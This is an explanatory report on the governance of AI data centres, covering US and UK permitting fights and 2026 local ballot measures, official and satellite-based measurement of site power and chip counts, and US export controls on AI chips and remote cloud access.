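On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power and meet another condition, such as a commitment of at least $500 million from the sponsor. Trump told agencies to find ways to exempt these projects from full environmental review, and to presume that a federal grant or loan covering less than half the cost does not by itself make a review necessary. He also told the Environmental Protection Agency to look for changes to its air and water rules that would speed up permits.

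The order can't rezone a field in Indiana, because the president can only direct federal agencies. It can still affect state decisions, since state agencies issue air permits under federal rules.

Developers may be able to avoid needing a county board's approval by building on federal land. Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, but the law is less settled on how far it binds a private company that leases the land. In his order, Trump told the departments that hold suitable land to offer it for data centres. The Energy Department then named four of its sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. A tenant there would still need power, and an air permit for any turbines.

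States can limit local refusals most directly, because towns and counties get their zoning powers from the state. In 2025 West Virginia barred counties and cities from using their zoning, noise or lighting rules against data centres that the state certifies as "high impact". As passed, the law also leaves the host county only 30% of the property tax from such a project. Pennsylvania's limit is older and more general. Its courts don't let a municipality exclude a lawful land use altogether, so a township can restrict data centres to certain zones but probably can't ban them everywhere.

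### Ballots and pauses in 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for certain industrial projects. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across the measures rejected data-centre development and that citizens, not officials, started more than half of them. It also cites a campaign group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

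Some of these measures last only 180 days, and several apply only above a size limit, often 25 MW, so the headlines that described them all as bans were wrong. But Epoch AI estimates the computing hardware at Colossus 2 alone at about 50 times that limit, so such a limit effectively bans frontier data centres. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

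Measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the 77% doesn't reflect national opinion. But The New Republic also cites an August survey by the news outlet Heatmap in which 75% of the public opposed data centres in their own communities, so the voters may not have been very unusual.

The votes will probably affect future projects more than existing ones, because state law often protects projects that already have their approvals, under the doctrine of vested rights. National Law Review notes early market commentary that finished sites are becoming more valuable because rivals will find it harder to build, which would mean the votes have helped the companies that built first.

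Texas tried a pause on a much larger scale. By August 2026, requests to the state's grid operator, ERCOT, totalled more than 474 gigawatts (GW), about five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres among them. ERCOT responded by pausing Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users, and approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. The pause on approvals didn't cover other large users, such as factories, and a data centre could avoid it by making all its own power.

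Many of the paused requests were never likely to become buildings. In September ERCOT sorted them:

| ERCOT's provisional sorting | Projects | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier of Batch Zero | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Lower tier of Batch Zero | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The top tier alone would use nearly three-quarters as much power as the grid's record peak.

On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres. The halt could affect sites with their own turbines. Within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants meant to supply data centres, according to a report by FracTracker and Public Citizen that Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary said no permits had been approved.

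That halt lasted eight weeks. On Friday 13 November the governor's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and by Monday the agency was issuing permits again. The first appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at Starbase. ERCOT's findings weren't due until 10 December, so outsiders couldn't check whether the audit supported the restart. As of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended, so a project could have its air permit and still be unable to connect to the grid.

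Abbott could start and end the permit halt by letter, without a hearing or a vote. Gina Hinojosa, who beat him in November, may halt permits again the same way. She has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

### A minister's approval at Iver

In England, local councils decide most planning applications, but a developer can appeal a refusal to the national government. The developer Greystoke wanted to build a data centre on a former landfill at Iver, west of London, in the green belt, where planning policy restricts building. Buckinghamshire Council refused a 147 MW version, and a minister dismissed Greystoke's appeal in October 2023. Greystoke then proposed a 90 MW version, which the council also refused, and the new Labour government took over the appeal.

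Matthew Pennycook, the planning minister, approved the data centre in July 2025. In his decision letter, *Appeal made by Greystoke Land and Altrad UK Limited* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2025), he accepted that the buildings would significantly harm the landscape. But the area around Slough needed an estimated 2,486 MW of extra data-centre capacity by 2029, and no alternative site was available. He also disagreed with his inspector about how much the site contributed to the green belt, so he gave no weight to the harm to the green belt's openness.

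Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged the approval of the Iver data centre in the High Court. In such a case, the court decides only whether the minister followed the law, not whether the project is a good idea. The government had decided that the project didn't need an environmental impact assessment, partly because the developer had proposed measures to limit its effects, such as using low-carbon energy. But the permission didn't require the developer to carry out all of those measures, and without them the reason for skipping the assessment no longer applied. In January 2026 the government conceded a "serious logical error" and said the approval should be quashed.

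Greystoke continued to fight the case alone until April, when it agreed to make the measures binding through a contract with the council, according to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026). The campaigners did not get the data centre refused, and Global Action Plan's head of campaigns, Oliver Hayes, complained that residents would still have to live next to it without knowing why it was needed.

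Councils may receive fewer of these applications in future. Since January 2026, developers in England have been able to ask for a project to count as nationally significant, in which case a minister decides it from the start, according to WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026). The courts can still review that decision.

### National need and local costs

The argument for overriding local refusals is that people all over the country share whatever benefits a frontier model brings to medicine, the economy or the armed forces, while the noise, the fumes and much of the demand for water stay within a few miles of the data centre. Each town can therefore have good reason to refuse, but if every town does, the country goes without something most of its people may want. Governments already override local objections to motorways and reservoirs for this reason. Delay also helps rival countries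 if computing capacity is a strategic asset.

This argument depends heavily on the words "every town", because a single refusal does little national harm when a company can train its models a continent away from the users. At Iver, Pennycook accepted a need for capacity around Slough in particular, which wouldn't justify putting a training site there. November's votes made general refusal more plausible, but 41 local measures cover a small part of the country, and ERCOT's top tier still holds 204 projects. Permission is often not the main obstacle. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years.

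Defenders of local control can accept that data centres benefit the country and still argue that the people who bear the burdens need something to bargain with. After Tucson rejected Project Blue, the developer redesigned the site to cool its equipment without the city's water and carried on under the county's approval. At Iver, the environmental promises became binding only after opponents went to court. A national government could in principle impose such conditions itself, or pay the towns that host data centres, but West Virginia took away local control and most of the property tax in the same law. Another concern is who ends up with the sites. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, said in an article that Mother Jones republished from the news outlet Capital B that companies are choosing "marginalized and predominantly Black communities". Overriding refusals everywhere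 would make that worse if companies then built wherever residents were least able to fight in court.

Local control is also flawed, because a data centre can harm people outside the town or county that accepts it. A council in Mississippi can welcome turbines whose fumes drift into Tennessee, and a county that wants a data centre can raise electricity bills for people in the next county. A state utility commission or a federal air rule deals with those harms better than a town vote can. Noise and land use mainly affect the neighbours, so the case for letting a higher government overrule them on those issues is much weaker, unless it can show that the country is running out of places to build.

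## Measuring data centres from official reports, public records and satellite images

National and local governments should know how much power existing data centres use when they decide whether to support more, but the United States has no official count. Utilities report their sales to the federal government under broad headings such as "commercial" and "industrial", according to Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*, so data centres are not counted separately from shops and factories. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has to model the national total. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) start from shipments of computing equipment and estimate that data centres could use 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity by 2030. Better figures have to come from operators, if a government compels them to report, or from photographs and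 public records.

### What operators report, and to whom

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires anyone who operates a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database every year. Operators must report the data centre's owner, operator and location, its energy and water use, and how much of the energy came from backup generators. They don't have to name their customers or count their AI chips. The closest figure to a chip count is a performance score for the servers.

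The Commission and the national government can see each site's figures but must keep them confidential. The regulation treats every single-site figure in the database as commercially sensitive, including water use, whether or not a competitor could use it. The public gets totals and averages for each country and for the EU. These reveal little about a frontier data centre, because the top size class starts at 10 MW, so a bank's 12 MW site is in the same class as a 1,000 MW AI campus. In a small country, though, one very large new site might noticeably raise the national total.

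In September 2026 the European Commission proposed labels that would let the public compare data centres, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). A site would get an A for energy efficiency if it used at most 1.15 units of energy in total for each unit that reached the computers, and a G if it used more than 1.9. An enormous site could earn an A, so residents would still need to know its total energy use. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise the plan before it could take effect.

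The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is at an earlier stage. In March it launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area, and identified 196 companies to ask (EIA, 2026). In an April 2026 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA administrator Tristan Abbey called the pilots a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey. On 27 November the agency proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, for data centres designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. It expects 1,400 respondents and would publish only aggregate figures, but its notice does not settle whether responses would be mandatory, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Congress also passed a bill on 1 December that would require EIA to count computing sites in its regular utility statistics, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a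 Taiwanese summary of a US legal note.

Malaysia's plan is the only one of these that counts chips. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, has since narrowed the requirement to GPUs covered by US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027. Operators have not yet given Johari's ministry details about their customers in China, and most have promised their clients confidentiality.

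A bill in the US House would go further by publishing online annual reports from each AI data centre above 50 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill exempts confidential commercial information, and companies would surely try to use that exemption.

| Scheme | Smallest site covered | Main items reported | Who sees one site's figures |
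|---|---|---|---|
| EU database, in force | 500 kW | Owner, location, energy, water, server performance | The Commission and that country's government |
| Form EIA-872, proposed | 1 MW | Energy use, physical and operating characteristics | EIA |
| Malaysia, announced | Not announced | Operator, location, power use, imports of US-controlled GPUs | The government; public access not announced |
| US House bill, pending | Above 50 MW | Environmental impacts | The public, with the exception for confidential information |

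ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, sent data-centre developers more than 250 questions for the governor's audit and received answers for 95% of the projects. It then asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their energy use, water use, noise levels and location. By 3 December, developers had agreed for only six projects, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thinks the request for exact coordinates put some developers off, and will now ask only for the county. More may agree, but refusing has few consequences for developers because regulators won't publish a list of those that refuse.

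### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Satellites can photograph data centres without the operators' permission. Epoch AI first finds candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and commercial databases. Its researchers then check satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. After they read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they resembled those at Amazon's site in Indiana. Older images also show roughly when construction began and when each roof went on.

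Permits and company statements provide details that satellite images can't show. An air permit lists a site's backup generators and their power. The total is often roughly equal to the site's peak demand, although the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup. A permit application may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on power, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

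Where it lacks such documents, Epoch AI relies more on the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so a data centre with equipment that can remove 100 MW of heat probably has computers that use somewhat less than 100 MW. Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity from the size and number of the fans, using a statistical model it built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

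The model has done well so far. In the two cases where Epoch AI later learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Elsewhere they were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure, such as one calculated from a known number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the reference data, which makes this a weaker test. The product specifications suggest that the real capacity could be as little as half the estimate or as much as double, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

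Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The figure exposed the mistake, but the same mistake at a smaller building might have produced a plausible one. Other analysts would also find it hard to repeat the work exactly because, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI's published method does not detail how to read the images.

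### From seven cooling towers to a number of chips

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI uses a model to estimate that the towers can together remove 210.5 MW of heat, or about 30 MW each. A permit provides an independent check, because it lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, each 3 gallons a minute carries away 4.396 kW, so this flow would remove 211.7 MW, within 1% of the estimate.

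The computers must use less than the 210.5 MW of heat that the towers remove, because some of that heat comes from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site at its peak uses 1.2 times as much power as its computers do, and that the heat to be removed lies between the two. Dividing 210.5 MW by 1.1, a middle value, gives an estimate of 191 MW for the computers. Epoch AI's 80% margin of error is a factor of 1.4 either way, which gives a range of 137 to 268 MW.

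The number of chips that 191 MW can run depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI multiplies the power of a Google chip by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server, the networking and other equipment. If each chip draws 600 watts, the total is 1,044 watts per chip, and 191 MW would run about 183,000 chips. But Epoch AI thinks the Omaha site contains four types of Google chip. The table uses 300 and 1,000 watts per chip as illustrative limits, not as Google's specifications.

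| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 137 MW | 191 MW | 268 MW |
| Chips, if each is known to draw 600 watts | 131,000 | 183,000 | 257,000 |
| Chips, if each could draw 300 to 1,000 watts | 79,000 | 183,000 | 513,000 |

The highest chip count is 6.5 times the lowest, although the highest power figure is only about twice the lowest. The extremes are unlikely because both errors would have to shift the count in the same direction, and this building's permit makes a large error in the cooling capacity less likely. However, the calculation assumes that Google needs all seven cooling towers on a hot day. If one is a spare, the middle estimate falls to 164 MW and about 157,000 chips.

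Computing capacity is harder still to estimate, because newer chips do more work per watt and workers can install them without changing anything on the roof. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of IT power, with computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s. For the third quarter of 2028 it projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100s. Power would rise by two-thirds, while computing capacity would grow to four and a half times its earlier level. Someone who knew the site's power exactly, but didn't know whether Google had replaced the chips, could be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of nearly three.

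This also limits what Malaysia can learn from electricity bills. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* objects that the power a chip draws varies in practice and that the plan lacks physical audits. Power use alone is therefore a poor way to count chips, but the ministry would also have the import figures. Running 10,000 H100s at full load takes roughly 12 to 15 MW, so if a company that imported that many never draws more than 2 MW, most of them are idle or somewhere else. Comparing imports with power use could expose a large diversion, but not a few hundred missing chips.

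Cooling equipment also shows only how much power a site could use. To estimate actual use, a Harvard-led team took 675 candidate sites from a data vendor and confirmed 403 of them with satellite images and building maps. It multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and by the share of capacity it assumed was in use, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*. The team's central estimate was 82 terawatt-hours a year, with a range of 68 to 99 depending on the assumed load, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study* (2026). The sites' average capacity was 39.9 MW, so these figures imply that the team assumed they ran at about 58% of capacity, with a range of 48% to 70%.

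Sales records suggest a higher total than the study's, at least in Virginia. The study attributes about 15% of the state's electricity sales to the data centres it covered, while the utility Dominion Energy estimates that data centres bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The two figures cover different areas and periods, and the study left out smaller data centres, so the gap doesn't show that the study's method is wrong. It is still a reason for regulators to prefer meter readings.

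### Tenants, training runs and security

An accurate chip count doesn't show who is using the chips. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre owned by YTL in Johor, Malaysia. Speedmatrix's parent, Megaspeed, said it took its export-control obligations "extremely seriously", and Malaysian agencies are still checking. If the report is right, satellite images could not have revealed that Alibaba was the customer. YTL might not have known either, since a landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips. Customer checks under export rules are meant to provide this information.

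Outsiders can't see what the chips are doing either. An operator can use the same building to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. A utility might notice a training run, because thousands of chips pause and resume together and make the electrical load swing, but normally only the utility and its customer see those readings. None of the reporting schemes described above covers what an operator trains.

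Satellite images also show little of a data centre's security. They show fences and gatehouses, which help protect against physical intrusion, but not who can copy the model weights over the network or how carefully the company checks its staff.

### Could a large AI project stay hidden?

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the cooling equipment alone is usually enough to identify a new data centre of several hundred megawatts, so a builder who wanted to conceal one would have to make it look like something else.

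A builder could hide a large project by spreading it across many sites. A 1,000 MW project could occupy 25 sites of 40 MW, the average size in the Harvard-led study, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 MW. Epoch AI usually counts buildings as one data centre only if they are less than about 10 km apart, so it could record the sites it did find as separate projects. The builder would need 25 sets of permits and power contracts, each involving people who might reveal the project. Training one model across distant sites also requires fast links between them, though Google reported training its first Gemini models across several data centres. Smaller projects are easier to hide. The new US export rule can require a licence for computing power equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), and those would use only about a megawatt. Satellite images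 would probably never reveal such a cluster, but the EU's reporting threshold is low enough to cover it.

Putting the computers underground would hide the building, but fans and cooling towers removing the heat at the surface would give the site away. A river or the sea could absorb the heat instead, but removing 200 MW with water that warms by 10°C would take nearly five tonnes of water every second. That requires large intake and discharge pipes, and the warm water could show up in thermal images. Digging the halls would also leave a lot of rock to move. An old mine beside a power station would be a better hiding place, because people expect heat and power lines there. The owner would still have to conceal the chip deliveries and keep the workers quiet.

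A cloud company could hide a project most easily in data centres it already runs. The buildings are already known, and their exteriors don't have to change when the company assigns the chips to a secret customer. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

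Chip sales offer a partial check, since a large secret project needs chips that somebody made and sold. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its dataset covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in small, older or foreign sites that Epoch AI hasn't catalogued, and nobody need be hiding it. But the 46% includes Colossus 2, the biggest known data centre, so on the central estimate a secret project of that size could fit within the missing capacity. A secret project inside a catalogued cloud site wouldn't appear as missing capacity.

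## How export controls reach AI chips and the data centres that use them

US law increasingly requires companies that sell AI chips to ask, before shipping them, who will rent them. Satellite images of a data centre can't show this. American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, and US export rules apply to those chips abroad, even inside foreign-made servers. Since November 2026 the rules have also covered customers who rent chips from foreign data centres.

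### How regulators measure a chip

BIS, the agency that administers these rules, decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do each second at its theoretical peak. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it as two. The bit length is how many bits each number takes up. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. BIS uses whichever bit length gives the highest result.

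Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations a second for the H100 on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes a shortcut that skips half the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ignores the shortcut, which leaves 1,979 trillion. This figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives the chip's total processing performance (TPP), 15,832. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is on the control list, and the H100 has more than three times that.

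### How a licence decision works

Suppose that a US exporter wants to send 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway that already has 4,000. The data centre will rent 800 of its chips to the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company. The exporter has to answer five questions:

1. Is the item on the control list? Yes. BIS lists both the chips and the computers that contain them.
2. Where is it going? Norway is a US ally, and the destination alone doesn't trigger a licence. For Malaysia it would, unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States.
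3. Who is the user? If the Chinese subsidiary were buying the chips, the exporter would need a licence even though the chips were going to Norway. Here the buyer is a Norwegian operator, and the exporter checks that it isn't on a US list of restricted companies.
4. What is the use? The data centre will give a Chinese-owned company access to 800 × 15,832, or about 12.7 million TPP. The limit is 12 million, so the exporter needs a licence. At 700 chips it wouldn't.
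5. What does the exporter know? The limit on rentals applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the use, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this includes "an awareness of a high probability". An exporter can't protect itself by not asking.

An exporter that needs a licence may still get one. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which in practice means BIS nearly always refuses them.

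### The rules from 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls covered chips that combined high processing performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, an H100 with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a criterion, which brought the H800 under control. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

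In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and capped the total TPP that many of them could import. It also added a control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The chip industry objected strongly. In *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had not formally consulted companies and that the rule "risks undermining U.S. leadership". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the rule was never enforced.

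In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell some chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips have TPPs of around 36,000 to 40,000, well over the limit.

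To get this review, the exporter must certify that:

- the sale won't delay any order from a US customer or use factory capacity that US customers need;
- its shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States;
- an independent US laboratory will test samples from every shipment;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that prohibited users can't reach the chips over a network.

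It must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Morgan Lewis adds that President Trump tied the policy to the government receiving 25% of the revenue.

The cap of one half is generous. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, equal to about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2. But a Chinese company that wants the same chips for its own site in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial. BIS may want to discourage hidden purchases through third countries, but the rules give Chinese companies a better chance of getting H200s in China than abroad.

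### The rule of November 2026

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026 without the usual prior period for public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue the rule.

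An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the chips added together. The rule applies to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

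Two sites count as one if their operator has linked them to share work or data as a single system. The law firms' accounts don't make clear whether the limit applies to each restricted company or to all of them together. Katten advises operators to count the compute for each customer group, while WilmerHale says BIS counts what the covered "companies" receive at a site.

The exporter also has to look beyond the data centre's direct customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the licence requirement can also apply if a French company rents the chips and uses them to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information about its customers and their owners, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt. A landlord in YTL's position in Malaysia could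 now miss out on its next shipment of chips if it doesn't know enough about its customers.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Ireland takes on a large Chinese customer two years after the chips arrived, BIS treats this as a transfer, even though the chips have not moved. The operator then needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement.

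Operators that already served restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition they would be breaking by continuing without one.

The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those on shopping sites, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. But Katten notes that the rule's introduction allows operators serving such systems only the same 90 days before they need a licence. The two passages seem to contradict each other, so a company would be wise to ask BIS before relying on the exemption.

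BIS had long told companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS can reply that it is regulating where chips go and how people use them, which the 2018 export-control law plainly allows. That argument works well for new shipments, but less well for chips that arrived legally years ago and have not moved since.

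BIS also maintains that an older control already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. On that reading, a site with 400 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, needed a licence even though it was far below 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

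#### Six destinations and the end of the weights control

Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. BIS will consider how good each country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, so Microsoft can probably keep expanding in Johor more easily than a Malaysian company can. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department could impose import restrictions, among other measures, on countries that tolerate evasion.

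The position of the United Arab Emirates is less certain. Holland & Knight reports a separate licence requirement for chips going there, with an exception for transactions that involve only approved entities. Katten names only the other five countries, as does Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Commerce Department had loosened its controls on sales to the Emirates only four months earlier, in July (Hawkins, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, 2026). A requirement with that exception would fit with the July change and with the separate agreements the United States has made in the Gulf.

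The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Nobody had enforced that control, so the repeal changes little in practice, but US export rules now have no control written specifically for weights. Sanctions and the bans on certain users and uses can still apply. BIS has kept some indirect influence, because a company that rents chips abroad and supplies models to a Chinese company can trigger the licence requirement for the chips.

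### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757 H100s, since the 758th would just exceed the limit. That agrees with the press figure of about 750. With newer chips the number is smaller:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 0.9–1.1 MW |
| Nvidia GB200, per processor | 40,000 | 300 | 0.5 MW |

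The 300 processors would fill just over four racks. Colossus 2 draws more than a thousand times as much power as the H100s would. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

A cluster within the limit can still do serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so DeepSeek's cluster came to about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. On 757 H800s, which would fit within the limit, the same training run would have taken about five months instead of two. These figures exclude earlier experiments, and the best models of late 2026 need far more computing. A lower limit would catch more projects like V3, but would also require licences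 for many ordinary business customers.

TPP also doesn't measure how long the chips are used. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, while one that rents 700 for three years doesn't, even though it does far more computing.

### Who learns what from the controls

Under these rules the government can get the two facts that are hardest to learn from outside a building, the number of chips and the names of the customers. The information reaches different people:

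| Information | Who gathers it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign data centre's checks on its customers and their owners | The exporter, from the data centre | The exporter, and BIS on request |
| Shipments to US-owned recipients in the five countries | The exporter, every month | BIS |
| Customers and compute under the recommender exemption | The supplier | BIS |
| Certain remote users of H200-class chips sent to China | The licence applicant | BIS and the other agencies that review the licence |

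The monthly reports list the product, quantity and total processing performance (TPP) of each shipment, along with the parties' ultimate parent companies (National Law Review, 2026). BIS could therefore get a good count of the chips at a US company's new site in Malaysia by adding up the reports, instead of estimating it from the cooling equipment.

The reports cover only exported chips, so they leave out chips that stay in the United States, including those at sites in Omaha and Memphis. The US government may therefore soon have better records of AI chips in Johor than in Tennessee.

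The public sees almost none of this, since the law generally keeps licence information confidential. BIS can also impose a restriction without announcing it, by writing to a single company that a certain product now needs a licence. The November rule adds a similar power for data centres. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip with a TPP of only 2,368 but with fast memory. The public found out about a week later, because Nvidia had to warn its investors that it could lose up to $5.5 billion. A privately held company might not have disclosed the requirement.

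### Diversion and enforcement

Guilty pleas are the clearest records of diversion. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had admitted their part in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,000 chips, or seven times the November limit. On the same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

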